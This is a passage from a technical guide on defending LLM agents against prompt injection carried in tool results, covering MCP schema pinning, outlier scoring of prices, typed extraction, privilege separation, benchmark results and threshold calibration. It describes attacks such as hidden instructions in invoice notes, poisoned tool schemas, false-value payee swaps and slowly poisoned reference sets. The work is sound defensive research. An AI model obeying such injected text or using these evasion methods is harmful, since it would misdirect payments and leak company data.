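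Broken schemas don't seem to be a problem. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) found no fatal schema error in any of 2,766 tools on 195 randomly drawn servers. But a correct schema can still be very loose. The schema for the Model Context Protocol's example weather tool requires a temperature, a humidity and a description of conditions. It would accept a temperature of 5,000 degrees, any text as the conditions, and any number of undeclared fields.

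A client can also validate one field and give the model another. A server returns a structured result in the `structuredContent` field and, to support older clients, should repeat the same data as text in the `content` field. The output schema covers only `structuredContent`, and the text can be worded differently. In one of the specification's examples, `structuredContent` lists two users as records, while `content` names them in a sentence. A client that validates the records but passes on the sentence hasn't checked what the model reads. Step 6 avoids this by creating the model's text from the validated object.

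Error messages can also carry text past the schema. When a tool fails, it reports the reason as ordinary text, and the specification recommends passing this text to the model so that it can correct its request. An outsider may be able to influence the message, for instance through the name of a file that the tool could not open. AWS recommends returning only the category of the failure, to hide internal details. Using a fixed list of categories also keeps an outsider's text out of the message. The validator's own messages need the same caution, because some validators quote the value they rejected, and an application that passes on such a message gives the model the rejected text.

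### When the server writes its own schema

When a server supplies an output schema, the client can check the server's results against it. This helps catch bugs but gives very little protection against a malicious server, because the attacker writes both the schema and the results. The attacker can declare a schema that accepts any object, or declare a strict one and return false values that satisfy it.

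The tool definition is also external input. According to *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026), a tool's description, the descriptions inside its input schema and the tool's response all enter the model's context word for word, and the framework validates none of them. A client that fetches a schema to protect the model can therefore expose the model to an instruction hidden in that schema.

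The remedy is to review the schema and pin it. Someone at the company reads the tool definition, closes the open fields, narrows the ranges and stores the result. The application then validates every record against the stored copy, even if the server's schema has changed. It also compares the server's current definition with the one the reviewer saw and suspends the tool if they differ. It should compare the parsed definitions, since a server may change the spacing or field order without changing the meaning.

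The company has to keep its own copy of the tool definitions because it may not find one anywhere else. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) collected the entire public MCP registry in August 2026, with 21,643 servers and 72,606 version records. None of the records contained a tool definition, because the registry's format has no field for one. A server's name and version number aren't a reliable substitute, because the server reports them itself, and the Model Context Protocol advises against relying on them for security decisions.

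A pinned schema can still change if it refers to another file. JSON Schema lets an author write "$ref" followed by a web address, and whoever controls that address can later replace the rules. MCP forbids clients and servers from fetching such references automatically. It recommends rejecting a schema with an unresolved reference, because a validator might otherwise accept any data where the rules are missing. It also recommends limiting schema depth and validation time, since an attacker can write a schema that is extremely slow to validate against.

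A changed tool definition may need another review even when the update breaks nothing. *SchemaCaps* (2026) compared releases of the official MCP servers and 15 popular third-party ones, and found 580 changes to input schemas that left every old call valid. Of these, 14.5% added or widened an argument whose wording suggested that it gave the agent more power, and a check for broken calls alone would have missed them all. These cases came from only six servers, so the share in other collections could be quite different. For results, the corresponding change is a new optional text field, which breaks nothing for a client with an open schema but gives outsiders another place to write.

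Pinning the schema constrains the format of a tool's output but not its content. If a server was trustworthy when it was reviewed and a criminal buys it a month later, it can still return well-formed invoices with false amounts.

### Measuring how far a number lies from earlier ones

A range in a schema must be wide enough to accept every legitimate record. The limit of €1,000 a night has to cover the most expensive hotel during the busiest trade fair, so it would also accept a charge of €900 for a €150 room. If the company has earlier prices for comparable rooms, it can check how far a new price is from those. That check again requires a reference set and a threshold, with their usual problems.

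An ordinary z-score, the distance from the mean in standard deviations, works badly on small samples because an outlier distorts both the mean and the standard deviation. No z-score in a sample of n values can exceed (n − 1)/√n. For ten values this maximum is 2.85, so a limit of 3 would never flag anything, even a price of a million euros.

The modified z-score uses the median and the median absolute deviation (MAD) instead. For a price x, it is

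M = 0.6745 · (x − median)/MAD.

In normally distributed data, the MAD is about 0.6745 standard deviations, so the constant puts M on the same scale as an ordinary z-score. Iglewicz and Hoaglin (1993), in *How to Detect and Handle Outliers*, suggest flagging values with M above 3.5 or below −3.5.

Take 98, 99, 100, 101 and 102 as the reference set. The median is 100. The distances from it are 2, 1, 0, 1 and 2, and their median is 1, so the MAD is 1. New prices then score as follows:

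| New price | Modified z-score | Result at a limit of 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 102 | 1.3 | Passes |
| 105 | 3.4 | Passes |
| 110 | 6.7 | Flagged |

Any price between about 94.8 and 105.2 passes, so if the true price is 100, an attacker can write 105 without the check catching it. Lowering the limit to 3 would catch 105, but the attacker could then write 104.

Iglewicz and Hoaglin give an example of the same problem without an attacker. Of 20 measurements, 19 lie between 7.36 and 7.92 and one is 17.64. A wrongly set instrument caused four errors, but only the 17.64 stands out. They recommend looking for the cause of an outlier because it may lead to others hidden among the normal values. Similarly, a flagged invoice price is a good reason to check everything else from the same supplier, including the invoices that passed.

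The chance of a false alarm grows with the number of records, as it does with the number of chunks in a long document. Iglewicz and Hoaglin calculate a 12.6% chance that at least one of 100 normally distributed values lies three or more standard deviations above the mean.

If a hotel has charged exactly €100 every time, the MAD is zero and the formula divides by zero. Any different price, even €100.50, is then treated as infinitely abnormal. Setting a minimum for the MAD, such as 1% of the median, fixes this.

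An attacker can also gradually shift the reference set. Suppose the defender always compares a new price with the last five accepted ones, and the original five arrived in rising order. The attacker submits 105, which passes with a score of 3.4 and replaces 98, the oldest price. Then 106 and 112 pass in turn. Each accepted price shifts the median, and the last two also widen the MAD. The attacker can then submit 120, which again scores 3.4 but would have scored 13.5 against the original five. The defender can prevent this by adding a price to the reference set only after a person or a second record has confirmed it.

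The prices in the reference set must also be comparable. Rates in Lisbon are a poor guide to rates in Zurich, so the company needs a separate reference set for each city and season, with enough confirmed prices in each. The JSON Schema keywords "if" and "then" allow a different range for each currency.

### When an honest provider changes its format

Suppose a hotel chain adds a city_tax field to its invoices. The schema doesn't declare this field, so the validator rejects every invoice from the chain, and the chain's false positive rate immediately rises from zero to 100%. A schema error like this repeats on every affected record until someone fixes it, whereas errors from statistical checks tend to be scattered.

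Such changes are common. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) tracked MCP servers across releases and found that 32.5% of the original tools had been modified by the latest version and another 22.1% deprecated. Some modifications changed only a tool's description, so the share with a new result format must be smaller than 32.5%.

A change to the Model Context Protocol can cause false rejections. Since the July 2026 revision, a structured result can be any JSON value, according to the protocol's *Key Changes* (2026). Clients written for the earlier format may reject a result that isn't an object, such as a plain list of invoices. To keep those clients working, the protocol's proposal for the change requires servers that return such values to send a text copy as well. But a client that switches to the text copy whenever validation fails lets in the records its schema rejected.

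The pattern of failures helps distinguish a format change from an attack. If every invoice from one provider starts failing on the same day for the same reason, the provider has probably released an update. A single failure among hundreds of valid records is more suspicious. AWS recommends an alarm if the rate of validation failures rises, because this may indicate injection attempts or a misconfiguration. To see these patterns, the company has to log the reason for each rejection. It should also quarantine rejected records so that it can process the legitimate ones later.

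A softer policy is to drop unknown fields and keep the rest of the record. The model never receives the undeclared field, so an attacker gains nothing by adding one, and most legitimate additions cause no interruption. In the city tax example, though, the remaining fields no longer add up, since 3 × 150 is not 456, so the rule at step 5 still stops the invoice. This is the right outcome, because the invoice includes a charge that the schema doesn't cover. Dropping a field can be dangerous when no such rule catches the change. For example, if a provider adds a field that marks an invoice as cancelled, the record without that field looks like a bill to be paid.

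The company can avoid much of the disruption by asking providers for advance notice of schema changes and accepting both the old schema and the reviewed new one during the transition. Someone under pressure to resume invoice processing may instead remove `"additionalProperties": false` and forget to put it back.

A provider can also change what a field means without changing its format. If the hotel chain starts reporting amounts in cents, a nightly rate of €150 becomes 15,000, and the range check rejects it. But a hostel bed at €9 becomes 900, which the schema accepts, and the total still equals the rate times the number of nights. A comparison with the hostel's earlier prices would catch this, so it is worth running the deviation check on records that have already passed the schema.

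## Extracting typed values so that free text is not passed on

A hotel invoice that passes validation can still contain an instruction in its notes field. To pay the invoice, the assistant needs the supplier's number, the currency and the total, but often not the notes. A company can therefore extract the values a task needs and keep the rest of the tool's output away from the model that decides what to do.

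Ordinary code can extract the values if the record has a separate field for each one. If a value such as a total appears only in the middle of an email, another language model usually has to read the prose. The protection then depends on which types this model may return and what enforces them.

### Tool Result Parsing

Yu, Cheng and Liu (2026), in *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing*, start from the observation that tools often return more than an agent needs. (An agent is a model that works through a task by calling tools.) An agent looking for someone's email address may also get a phone number, a description and comments, and injections often sit in this extra material. Their first module, ParseData, has three steps:

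1. The agent chooses a tool. Before it sees the result, a prompt asks which data it expects, in what format and under what constraints. A date might have to follow the pattern YYYY-MM-DD, and an age might have to lie between 0 and 120.
2. The tool runs. A separate prompt gives a model the result and the list of expected data, and asks for those values only, with "None" for any that are missing.
3. The agent receives the values instead of the original result.

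For the invoice, the agent might expect a total in euros above zero. The extraction returns 450, and the note never reaches the agent.

Extracting typed values doesn't work when the agent needs a long text, for example to summarise an email, because the extracted value is then the email itself, including any injection. A second module, CheckTool, shows the text to a model and checks whether the model tries to call a tool. If it doesn't, the text goes to the agent. If it does, the application either rejects the text or asks the model to remove the words that triggered the call. The application must intercept the trial call so that it doesn't run.

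Using both modules adds three or four model calls to every tool call.

### Fewer attacks and fewer completed tasks

Yu and colleagues tested the method on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 everyday tasks in four simulated domains: banking, the messaging service Slack, travel and office work. They used three models and three fixed attacks. One attack disguises the injected instruction as a to-do item, another tells the model to ignore its earlier instructions, and the strongest is written as an important message from the user.

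These are the results with extraction first and the trial call second:

| Model | Clean tasks completed, no defence | Clean tasks completed, with defence | Strongest attack, no defence | Strongest attack, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.9% | 48.5% | 26.5% | 0.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70b | 49.5% | 28.9% | 22.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-32b | 83.5% | 45.4% | 29.8% | 0.1% |

The average attack success rate was below 1% for every model. The published averages slightly understate the rate because they include a fourth result, 0%, from the run without an attack. Across the three attacks alone, the rates were 0.1–0.5%, compared with 11–14% without a defence.

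With the full defence, Qwen3 completed 38 percentage points fewer clean tasks, a loss of nearly half. Much of this loss comes from the trial call. Yu and colleagues found that models with stronger reasoning more often mistook ordinary data for a trigger and deleted it. When Qwen3 used extraction alone and could see the whole conversation, it completed 72.2% of clean tasks, and attacks succeeded 0.9% of the time. That would be a better trade-off for many applications, but it depends on the model. When Llama used extraction alone, showing it the whole conversation lowered its completion rate from 38.1% to 25.8%.

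With the trial call first, Qwen3 oddly completed a larger share of attacked tasks (about half) than of clean ones (37.1%). Yu and colleagues say the extra processing causes mistakes on clean data and acts as a defence during attacks. That explains why attacks do little damage, but not why Qwen3 would do better under attack. Part of the reason may be that AgentDojo pairs each task with every attack goal in its domain, so domains with many goals count for more in the attacked runs.

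### The extractor reads the attack

The extracting model has to read the whole tool result, including any injection. Its prompt tells it to ignore instructions in the result, but an attacker may be able to fool it as they could have fooled the agent. If the expected data includes a string, such as a meeting description, the extractor can return an instruction inside that string. The model also applies the format rules itself, and Yu and colleagues don't describe an ordinary program that would reject a badly formed value. Once an instruction gets through, it stays in the conversation and may influence what the agent expects from the next tool.

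The trial call might also miss an instruction that takes effect only in combination with the user's request, because it tests whether a text on its own triggers a tool call.

Yu and colleagues did not test an adaptive attacker, so their low rates show only that the method stops three known attacks. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) cites earlier work in which adaptive attacks broke eight other defences with success rates above 50%.

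### Separating the model that reads from the model that acts

A structured format gives some protection even when its fields contain free text, though much less than a separation of duties does. *ToolHazard* (2026) found that attacks succeeded substantially more often when tools returned free-form text than when they returned JSON or YAML.

Cheng and Tsao (2026), in *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, compared two defences using 649 malicious emails that had already succeeded against an undefended GPT-5 mini agent. When the same agent first had to turn the emails into JSON summaries, 92 attacks (14.2%) still succeeded. When one agent read the emails and a second, which saw only the first one's output, could send messages, two attacks succeeded. With both defences, none did. Because the emails were chosen for having already succeeded, the baseline success rate is 100% by construction,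 and some attacks might have failed on a second try without any defence. Cheng and Tsao did not test adaptive attacks.

The JSON summaries had text fields, and injected content leaked into 63.7% of them. The second agent didn't act on the injected content in these tests, but the format didn't prevent it from doing so.

A stricter design is the Dual LLM pattern, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. A quarantined model with no tools reads the external input and stores its answers in variables. A privileged model, which never sees external input, chooses the actions and can pass these variables to a tool without seeing their contents. It can forward an invoice this way, but it can't use the invoice's contents to decide whether to pay it.

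### Type-directed privilege separation

Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, let the quarantined model send some information to the privileged one, but only in these types:

| Type | Permitted values | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Integer | Whole numbers | Number of nights |
| Float | Decimal numbers | Nightly rate |
| Boolean | True or false | Whether breakfast is included |
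| Enum | One of a fixed list of strings | EUR, GBP or USD |

The quarantined model can return several such values together, including short arrays of them. The application's designer writes the list of strings for each enum in advance, so an attacker can't add to it. Constrained decoding enforces the types by limiting the model at each step to tokens that keep its output valid under the schema.

Jacob and colleagues built three agents that have to base decisions on untrusted text.

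The shopping agent reads product reviews, any of which could contain an injection. The quarantined model turns each review into two integer scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly it supports the product and one for how relevant it is. The privileged model sees the median of each score and the number of reviews.

The calendar agent arranges meetings by email. The quarantined model converts the other person's emails into a list of time slots from a fixed set. It puts the meeting's description in a variable that the privileged model can copy into the calendar but can't read.

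Extracting typed values is hardest for the bug-fixing agent, because bug reports explain problems in prose. The quarantined model returns a bug category, the expected size of the fix and a list of suspicious places in the code. It identifies each file by its number in a sorted list, and the application converts the number back into a file name. A planner that has not read the report then writes three possible plans. A judge that has read the report picks one plan and returns only its number.

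| Agent | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, defended | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The first two agents lost nothing, since their decisions depend on a few facts that fit into numbers and time slots. The bug-fixing agent lost about a third of its successful fixes. Jacob and colleagues say this is because natural-language context matters in real bug reports. They also had to experiment considerably on a separate set of bugs to find a schema that worked this well.

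### What each method guarantees

Tool Result Parsing relies on a model's judgement, so its protection is measured by an attack success rate, which a better attack could raise. Type-directed separation lets the quarantined model return only permitted values, none of which is an instruction, so even an attacker who controls that model completely can't use it to pass on an instruction.

The types still need limits. An integer with no maximum could have 200 digits, enough to encode about 80 characters of text. The privileged model probably wouldn't decode the number and obey the text, but setting a range removes the possibility and has no downside. Jacob and colleagues keep arrays short for the same reason.

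*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) ranks types by how much information they can carry. A Boolean carries one bit, an enum somewhat more, and a string has no fixed limit. Their system, FIDES, can therefore allow an important action to depend on an untrusted Boolean while blocking one that depends on an untrusted string. The privileged model writes a new schema for each question it asks, much as the agent in Tool Result Parsing states what it expects, so developers could avoid designing every schema by hand. Constrained decoding can enforce these schemas, but Costa and colleagues left it out of their AgentDojo tests, so their results don't show how well it works.

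### A choice between three values

Suppose the quarantined model reads the notes on each hotel invoice and returns one of three values: pay, hold or reject. It should return hold for a note about a disputed minibar charge.

A dishonest supplier writes a note telling the assistant to email the company's customer list to an outside address. The note may completely deceive the quarantined model, but that model can pass only one of three words to the privileged model, so the list is not sent.

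The same supplier could instead write a note that makes the quarantined model return "pay" for an invoice that should get "hold". Because "pay" is a permitted value, it passes every type check. A choice between three values carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, but that may be enough to decide whether the company pays €5,000. A supplier that sends 100 invoices can try to influence 100 such choices.

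The company can make the choice less valuable to an attacker by replacing the value "pay" with "no objection". An invoice marked "no objection" would still go through the usual checks on its amount and supplier, as if the notes field were empty, so an attacker could gain nothing by adding a note.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) states formally that when an agent's plan is fixed before it reads any external input, an injection can't add a tool call and can affect the run only through the values that the plan uses. Jacob and colleagues' agents are more flexible because the privileged model chooses its next action after seeing the values. A false value can therefore lead to a different call, but only to one that the model would make for some permitted value.

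### Blocking instructions doesn't block false values

Yu and colleagues acknowledge this gap in their method. In their example, a user asks the agent to pay a doctor, and the lookup returns an attacker's email address instead of the doctor's. The address has the right format and the user did ask for the payment, so neither module would flag it. Jacob and colleagues likewise say that their method doesn't prevent misinformation.

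Two benchmarks from November 2026 measure such attacks. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Right Tool, Wrong Parameters*, built 144 pairs of clean and attacked tasks in which the agent calls the right tool and the attacker tries to change a value, such as a recipient or an amount. They did not test Tool Result Parsing or type-directed separation, but the results for other defences with the model Qwen3.6-27B show how hard the problem is:

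| Defence | Attack success | Clean tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.1% | 90.3% |
| Spotlighting | 69.4% | 92.4% |
| DRIFT | 39.6% | 86.1% |
| AuthorityFlow | 9.0% | 82.6% |
| CaMeL | 0.7% | 43.8% |

Spotlighting marks external text as data, which doesn't help when the data itself is false. DRIFT removes suspected injections and compares each tool call with a plan. CaMeL records where every value came from and blocks calls that use values from sources that lack permission. It nearly eliminates the attacks but completes fewer than half as many attack-free tasks as the undefended agent.

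Wang and colleagues propose AuthorityFlow, which checks whether the evidence supports each important value and whether the source may determine that value for the task. It decides which sources may determine each value before it looks at the value itself. Without the check on sources, attacks succeeded 62.5% of the time. The results also depend on the quality of the verifier, which is itself a language model. With Llama-3.3-70B as the verifier, attack success rose to 24.3% and clean completion fell to 62.5%.

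The other benchmark, from Amazon, includes a buyer who claims a refund of $1,074.99 when the order record authorises $899.99. Both are valid amounts, so a typed extraction would pass either one. In *Beyond Instruction Override*, Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026) wrote several versions of each attack with the same harmful result. Some told the agent what to do, while others made a false claim about the current situation. Removing suspected injections cut the success rate of attacks that gave instructions from 15.0% to 2.4%, but cut that of attacks that made false claims only from 18.6% to 12.1%. CaMeL cut the overall attack success rate to 1.3% on this benchmark, but it completed only 13.3% of clean tasks, compared with 95.3% without a defence.

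In the refund case, the application can avoid the problem by always taking the amount from the order record. The quarantined model then only has to identify which order the buyer means. Similarly, the model in *CapLite* (2026) picks one identifier from a list of candidates and never writes the value itself. An attacker may still influence the pick. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) gives the example of a list of approved payees, which stops a payment to an unknown account but not a second payment to a company on the list.

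### Tasks that need the text itself

Costa and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by what the agent has to do with the data. Their percentages correspond to 26 tasks in which the agent only moves data from one tool to another, 51 in which a model has to process text but the result doesn't change the plan, and 20 in which the next action depends on the data. Typed values are most useful for the last group, and only if the facts that determine the next action fit into a schema.

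Some of those tasks ask the agent to follow instructions in external input, so a defence that keeps all outside instructions away from the privileged model also blocks ones the user wants followed. Many of the banking tasks, for example, tell the agent to read a file and do what the file says. FIDES blocks most of these by design, which is partly why it completed 52.5% of the banking tasks, compared with 98.8% for an ordinary GPT-4o agent.

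Summaries and replies are difficult for a different reason, which is that their output is free text. Suppose a hotel writes that it can keep the €180 rate if the guest arrives before six and pays in advance. A schema with fields for the answer (yes, no or counteroffer) and the rate would record "counteroffer" and 180, losing both conditions. The designer can add fields for arrival time and payment, but other hotels will set conditions that the designer didn't anticipate.

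The alternative is to let the quarantined model write text that the privileged model passes on without reading. If the privileged model sends a summary to the user's manager this way, an injection can't change the recipient, but it can still change the summary. Costa and colleagues mention an email that instructs the model to produce an empty summary, and *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) notes that an injection in calendar data can alter the content of an email that the agent sends.

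Replies can also leak private information. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* describes a quarantined model that has access to private notes as well as an incoming email. An injection in the email makes the model quote the notes in its reply, which the fixed plan then sends to the attacker. The model needs no tools for this, because the plan already included sending the reply. A company can prevent this leak by giving the model that drafts the reply only the email and the facts the reply needs, such as the dates of the trip. If the reply has to use confidential material, someone should read it before it is sent.

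## Choosing thresholds and combining the checks

A company that runs several of these checks has to set a threshold for each and decide what to do when they disagree. Both decisions depend on how many of its own inputs are malicious, which it can't learn from any published test.

### Rare attacks and false alarms

Suppose a company's assistants read 100,000 external inputs a day, and 10 of them are malicious. A check with a 95% detection rate and a 5% false positive rate flags 9 or 10 malicious inputs and about 5,000 clean ones, so about one flag in 530 is real. If a reviewer needs two minutes per flag, reviewing a day's flags takes 167 hours. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, the check flags about 100 clean inputs, one flag in 12 is real, and the review takes less than four hours.

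Let π be the share of inputs that are malicious, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate. The share of flags that are real is

πd/(πd + (1 − π)f).

For half the flags to be real in this example, f has to be about 1 in 10,500.

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about software that looks for break-ins in computer logs. In the paper's example, a small office produces a million log records a day, and two intrusions affect ten records each. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. If it catches only 70% of intrusions at that rate, the share of real alarms is still 58%. If it catches every intrusion but its false positive rate is 1 in 1,000, the share is 2%. The two anomaly detectors with published results at the time had false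 positive rates at least ten times too high. Axelsson also cites studies of plant operators which suggest that most people stop trusting an alarm by the time half its warnings are false.

By this standard, the false positive rates of 1.9% for CleanBase and 3–6% for RAGuard are far too high for a person to review every flag. A company could remove flagged documents automatically instead, but then the mistakes would affect users. With five documents per question and independent errors, a 5% false positive rate removes at least one clean document for 23% of questions, while a 0.1% rate does so for 0.5%.

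The threshold should also reflect what mistakes cost. Let C_m be the cost of missing an attack and C_f the cost of flagging a clean input. Flagging is cheaper on average if the input's score is more than

((1 − π)/π) · (C_f/C_m)

times as likely for a malicious input as for a clean one. With 10 attacks in 100,000 inputs and a miss that costs 1,000 times as much as a false alarm, the ratio has to exceed 10. If the assistant can make payments and a miss costs 100,000 times as much, a ratio of 0.1 is enough, so the company should flag even inputs that look fairly normal.

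Nobody knows this ratio for an attack they haven't seen, and an adaptive attacker can change it. It is easier to set the threshold by how many false positives the company can tolerate, because measuring the false positive rate requires only clean inputs.

### Setting a threshold with conformal p-values

*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to set a threshold for any anomaly score. The defender splits the clean documents into two groups. The first is used to fit the score, for example by estimating a centre and a covariance matrix. The second, the calibration set, is used only to set the threshold. This avoids the problem with Xian and colleagues' 95th-percentile threshold, which they set on the same documents they used to fit the score.

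If the calibration set has n documents, the conformal p-value of a new document x is

p(x) = (1 + number of calibration documents that score at least as high as x)/(n + 1).

The defender flags x if p(x) is at most α, the target false positive rate. Suppose four of 999 calibration documents score at least as high as a new travel policy. Its p-value is 5/1,000 = 0.005, so the defender flags it at a target of 1% but not at 0.1%.

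The method works because a new clean document is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so its chance of landing in the top ten is 1%. The scores don't have to follow a normal distribution. The guarantee covers only false positives, so an anomaly score made of random numbers would satisfy it but catch almost no attacks. The chance that a document is malicious depends on how rare attacks are, so a p-value of 0.005 doesn't mean that chance is 99.5%.

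With n calibration documents, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a 0.1% target needs at least 999 documents to flag anything. The guarantee holds only on average over many calibration sets, and the company has just one. For a single set, the actual false positive rate follows a beta distribution with parameters ℓ and n + 1 − ℓ, where ℓ is α(n + 1) rounded down and α is the target rate. With a 0.1% target, the chance that the actual rate is more than twice the target is 13.5% with 999 documents and about 0.5% with 9,999.

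Bates and colleagues also offer a stricter version, which raises the p-values so that the guarantee holds for, say, 90% of calibration sets. This makes the check less sensitive. With 1,000 calibration documents, one of their adjustments raises the smallest possible p-value from 0.001 to 0.0046, so the check can't flag anything at a 0.1% target until the company has about 4,600 calibration documents.

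A company that scans its collection overnight can instead control the share of flags that are false. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the kth value is at most kα/m, where α is the acceptable share of false flags, and flags the first k documents. Bates and colleagues prove that, with conformal p-values, this keeps the average share of false flags at or below α, even though the p-values all depend on the same calibration set. With 10 attacks among 100,000 documents and α = 0.5, the calibration set needs about 10,000 clean documents, even if every attack scores higher than all of the calibration documents.

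### Drift, contamination and mixed populations

These guarantees assume that new clean documents come from the same distribution as the calibration set. That distribution can change without any attack, for example when a hotel chain rewrites its confirmation emails. If clean scores follow a normal distribution and all rise by half a standard deviation, a 1% false positive rate becomes 3.4%, and a 0.1% rate becomes 0.5%.

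Drift often changes the number of flagged inputs. With 100,000 inputs a day and a steady flag rate of 0.1%, daily flags should vary by about 10 around an average of 100, so 200 flags in a day means something has changed. The cause could be a new email template or an attack, and someone has to look at the flagged inputs to find out. *ConfHit* (2026), a paper on statistical guarantees for AI-generated designs, mentions extensions of conformal p-values that account for a change in the mix of inputs. These extensions need an estimate of that change, and an attacker could distort the estimate by submitting many documents.

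Replacing old calibration documents with recent ones corrects for drift but can let poisoned documents into the set. Suppose 10 of 999 calibration documents are poisoned and score above all the clean ones. With a 0.1% target, the check flags a new document from the same attack only if it scores higher than all ten, and the chance of that is 1 in 11. Clean documents almost never score that high, so the false positive rate falls almost to zero. The company running the check sees fewer alarms and may conclude that the check has improved.

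Deleting the ten highest-scoring documents as a precaution isn't safe either. If they were clean, deleting them raises the actual false positive rate from 0.1% to about 1.1%, so someone should read them before deciding whether to remove them.

Even a clean and current calibration set can produce a misleading threshold if it mixes different kinds of text. Suppose 90% of inputs are prose and 10% are tables. A threshold with an overall false positive rate of 1% might flag 0.2% of the prose and 8.2% of the tables. Setting a separate threshold for each kind of text fixes this, but each kind then needs its own calibration set, with at least 999 documents for a target false positive rate of 0.1%.

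Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, think mixed sources explain why two filters failed in their tests. One filter used perplexity and the other used the length of the embedding vector, each with a single threshold. On NQ, the basic PoisonedRAG attack succeeded 62% of the time without a defence, 60% with the perplexity filter and 61% with the length filter. Both filters flagged almost no clean texts, so their thresholds may just have been too high.

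### Routing an input by type

AWS's *AGENTSEC08-BP01 Multi-layer input validation and prompt injection defense* recommends setting thresholds by the likelihood and impact of each risk instead of using the same one everywhere. It lists five routes into an agent's context: user messages, tool outputs, messages from other agents, retrieved content and the agent's stored memory. Each needs its own check, because an attacker needs only one unchecked route. According to AWS, companies most often forget to check retrieved content.

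An application can apply this advice, together with the checks from earlier sections, in five steps:

1. Record the input's route and source, and split it into structured fields and free text. Keep the original out of the model's context.
2. Validate the structured fields against the stored schema. Compare the numbers that pass with earlier confirmed values.
3. Score each piece of free text against a reference set for that route and type of text.
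4. Compare any claim that could change the answer or an action with other sources.
5. Choose a response for each part, and then decide whether the task can continue with what remains.

The schema check comes first because it is exact and takes little compute. If a record has the wrong format, there is no need to run a model on its comments.

| Response | When to use it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
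| Reject | The input breaks a fixed rule | An honest sender has to correct it and try again |
| Quarantine | The task needs the input, but a score or another source casts doubt on it | The task waits for a person |
| Strip | The task doesn't need the suspicious part | The removed text may contain a condition that matters |
| Pass with a warning | The evidence is unclear and a mistake would do little harm | The model may ignore the warning |

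Because of that last drawback, the application should also withhold tools that send data or money while the model works with a doubtful input.

AWS's filters can run in block mode, which gives a yes-or-no decision, or detect mode, which returns confidence scores and leaves the decision to the application. AWS recommends blocking even low-confidence matches for prompt attacks because these attacks can do severe damage. When attacks are rare, most of those matches will be false positives, so this policy makes more sense for an agent that can make payments than for one that only answers questions. AWS also warns that vague definitions of banned topics cause false positives, which lead teams to weaken or disable their filters.

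It also recommends logging blocked inputs and adjusting the filters monthly or quarterly, using samples of real traffic labelled with the right decision.

### A tool result with a number, a category and a comment

Suppose an employee asks the assistant to book a room in Lisbon, and a booking tool returns this record:

```json
{
  "nightly_rate": 480,
  "category": "standard",
  "comment": "Breakfast included. Rates are higher during the trade fair."
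}
```

The record passes the schema check because its rate is at most 1,000, its room category is one of the three allowed, and its comment is at most 200 characters.

The application then compares the rate with confirmed prices at this hotel. Standard rooms have a median price of €150 and a median absolute deviation of €10. The rate is €330 above that median, so its modified z-score is 0.6745 × 330/10, or about 22, far above the limit of 3.5. For suites, with a median of €450 and a deviation of €30, the same rate would score about 0.7, which is within the limit.

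Of 999 clean hotel comments, 310 score at least as high as this one, so its p-value is 0.311 and the check doesn't flag it. The comment also gives a good explanation for the high price. But the application shouldn't treat the comment as support for the price, because the same outsider supplied both and could have written the explanation to justify an inflated price.

A second booking service lists the room at €155. The application quarantines the price and asks the employee before booking. It strips the comment, since the booking doesn't need it. If the employee had asked about breakfast, a quarantined model could have read the comment and returned only true or false. The category can go to the main model unchanged.

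If the second service had also listed about €480, the price would probably be genuine. The application could then pass it on with a note that it exceeds the company's limit of €180.

### What several checks add

If any one of three independent checks can flag an input, and each has a false positive rate of 1%, together they flag 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%, of clean inputs. The company can instead require two or three checks to agree. Suppose each check also catches 60% of attacks, again independently. With 100,000 inputs a day, 10 of them malicious, the rules compare as follows:

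| Checks that must flag the input | False positive rate | Detection rate | Clean inputs flagged per day | Attacks caught per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 3.0% | 93.6% | 2,970 | 9.4 |
| Any two | 0.03% | 64.8% | 30 | 6.5 |
| All three | 0.0001% | 21.6% | 0.1 | 2.2 |

Requiring two failed checks looks like the best compromise, but real checks are rarely independent. A badly scanned page can have both high perplexity and an unusual embedding, so both checks may flag it. With this overlap, more than 30 clean inputs a day would fail two checks.

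A second check also adds little detection if it misses mostly the same attacks as the first. Suppose the first check catches 60% of attacks and the second catches only 20% of those that remain. Adding the second raises detection to 68% and, if false positives are still independent, nearly doubles the false positive rate. In Levi's experiment, embedding distance added no detections to TokenSAR's, and TriShieldRAG's layers failed together once the attacker dropped the copied question. Before adding another check, a company should test it on attacks that the existing checks missed.

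*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) argues for combining signals that work in different ways, because an attacker then has to evade all of them at once. It argues that strengthening one signal would probably help less, and that the most robust defences use things an attacker can't easily change, such as where a document came from.

To keep the combined false positive rate below 0.1%, the company can limit each of three checks to 0.033%. This works even if their errors are related, because the combined rate can't exceed the sum of the three rates. Each check needs at least 2,999 calibration documents.

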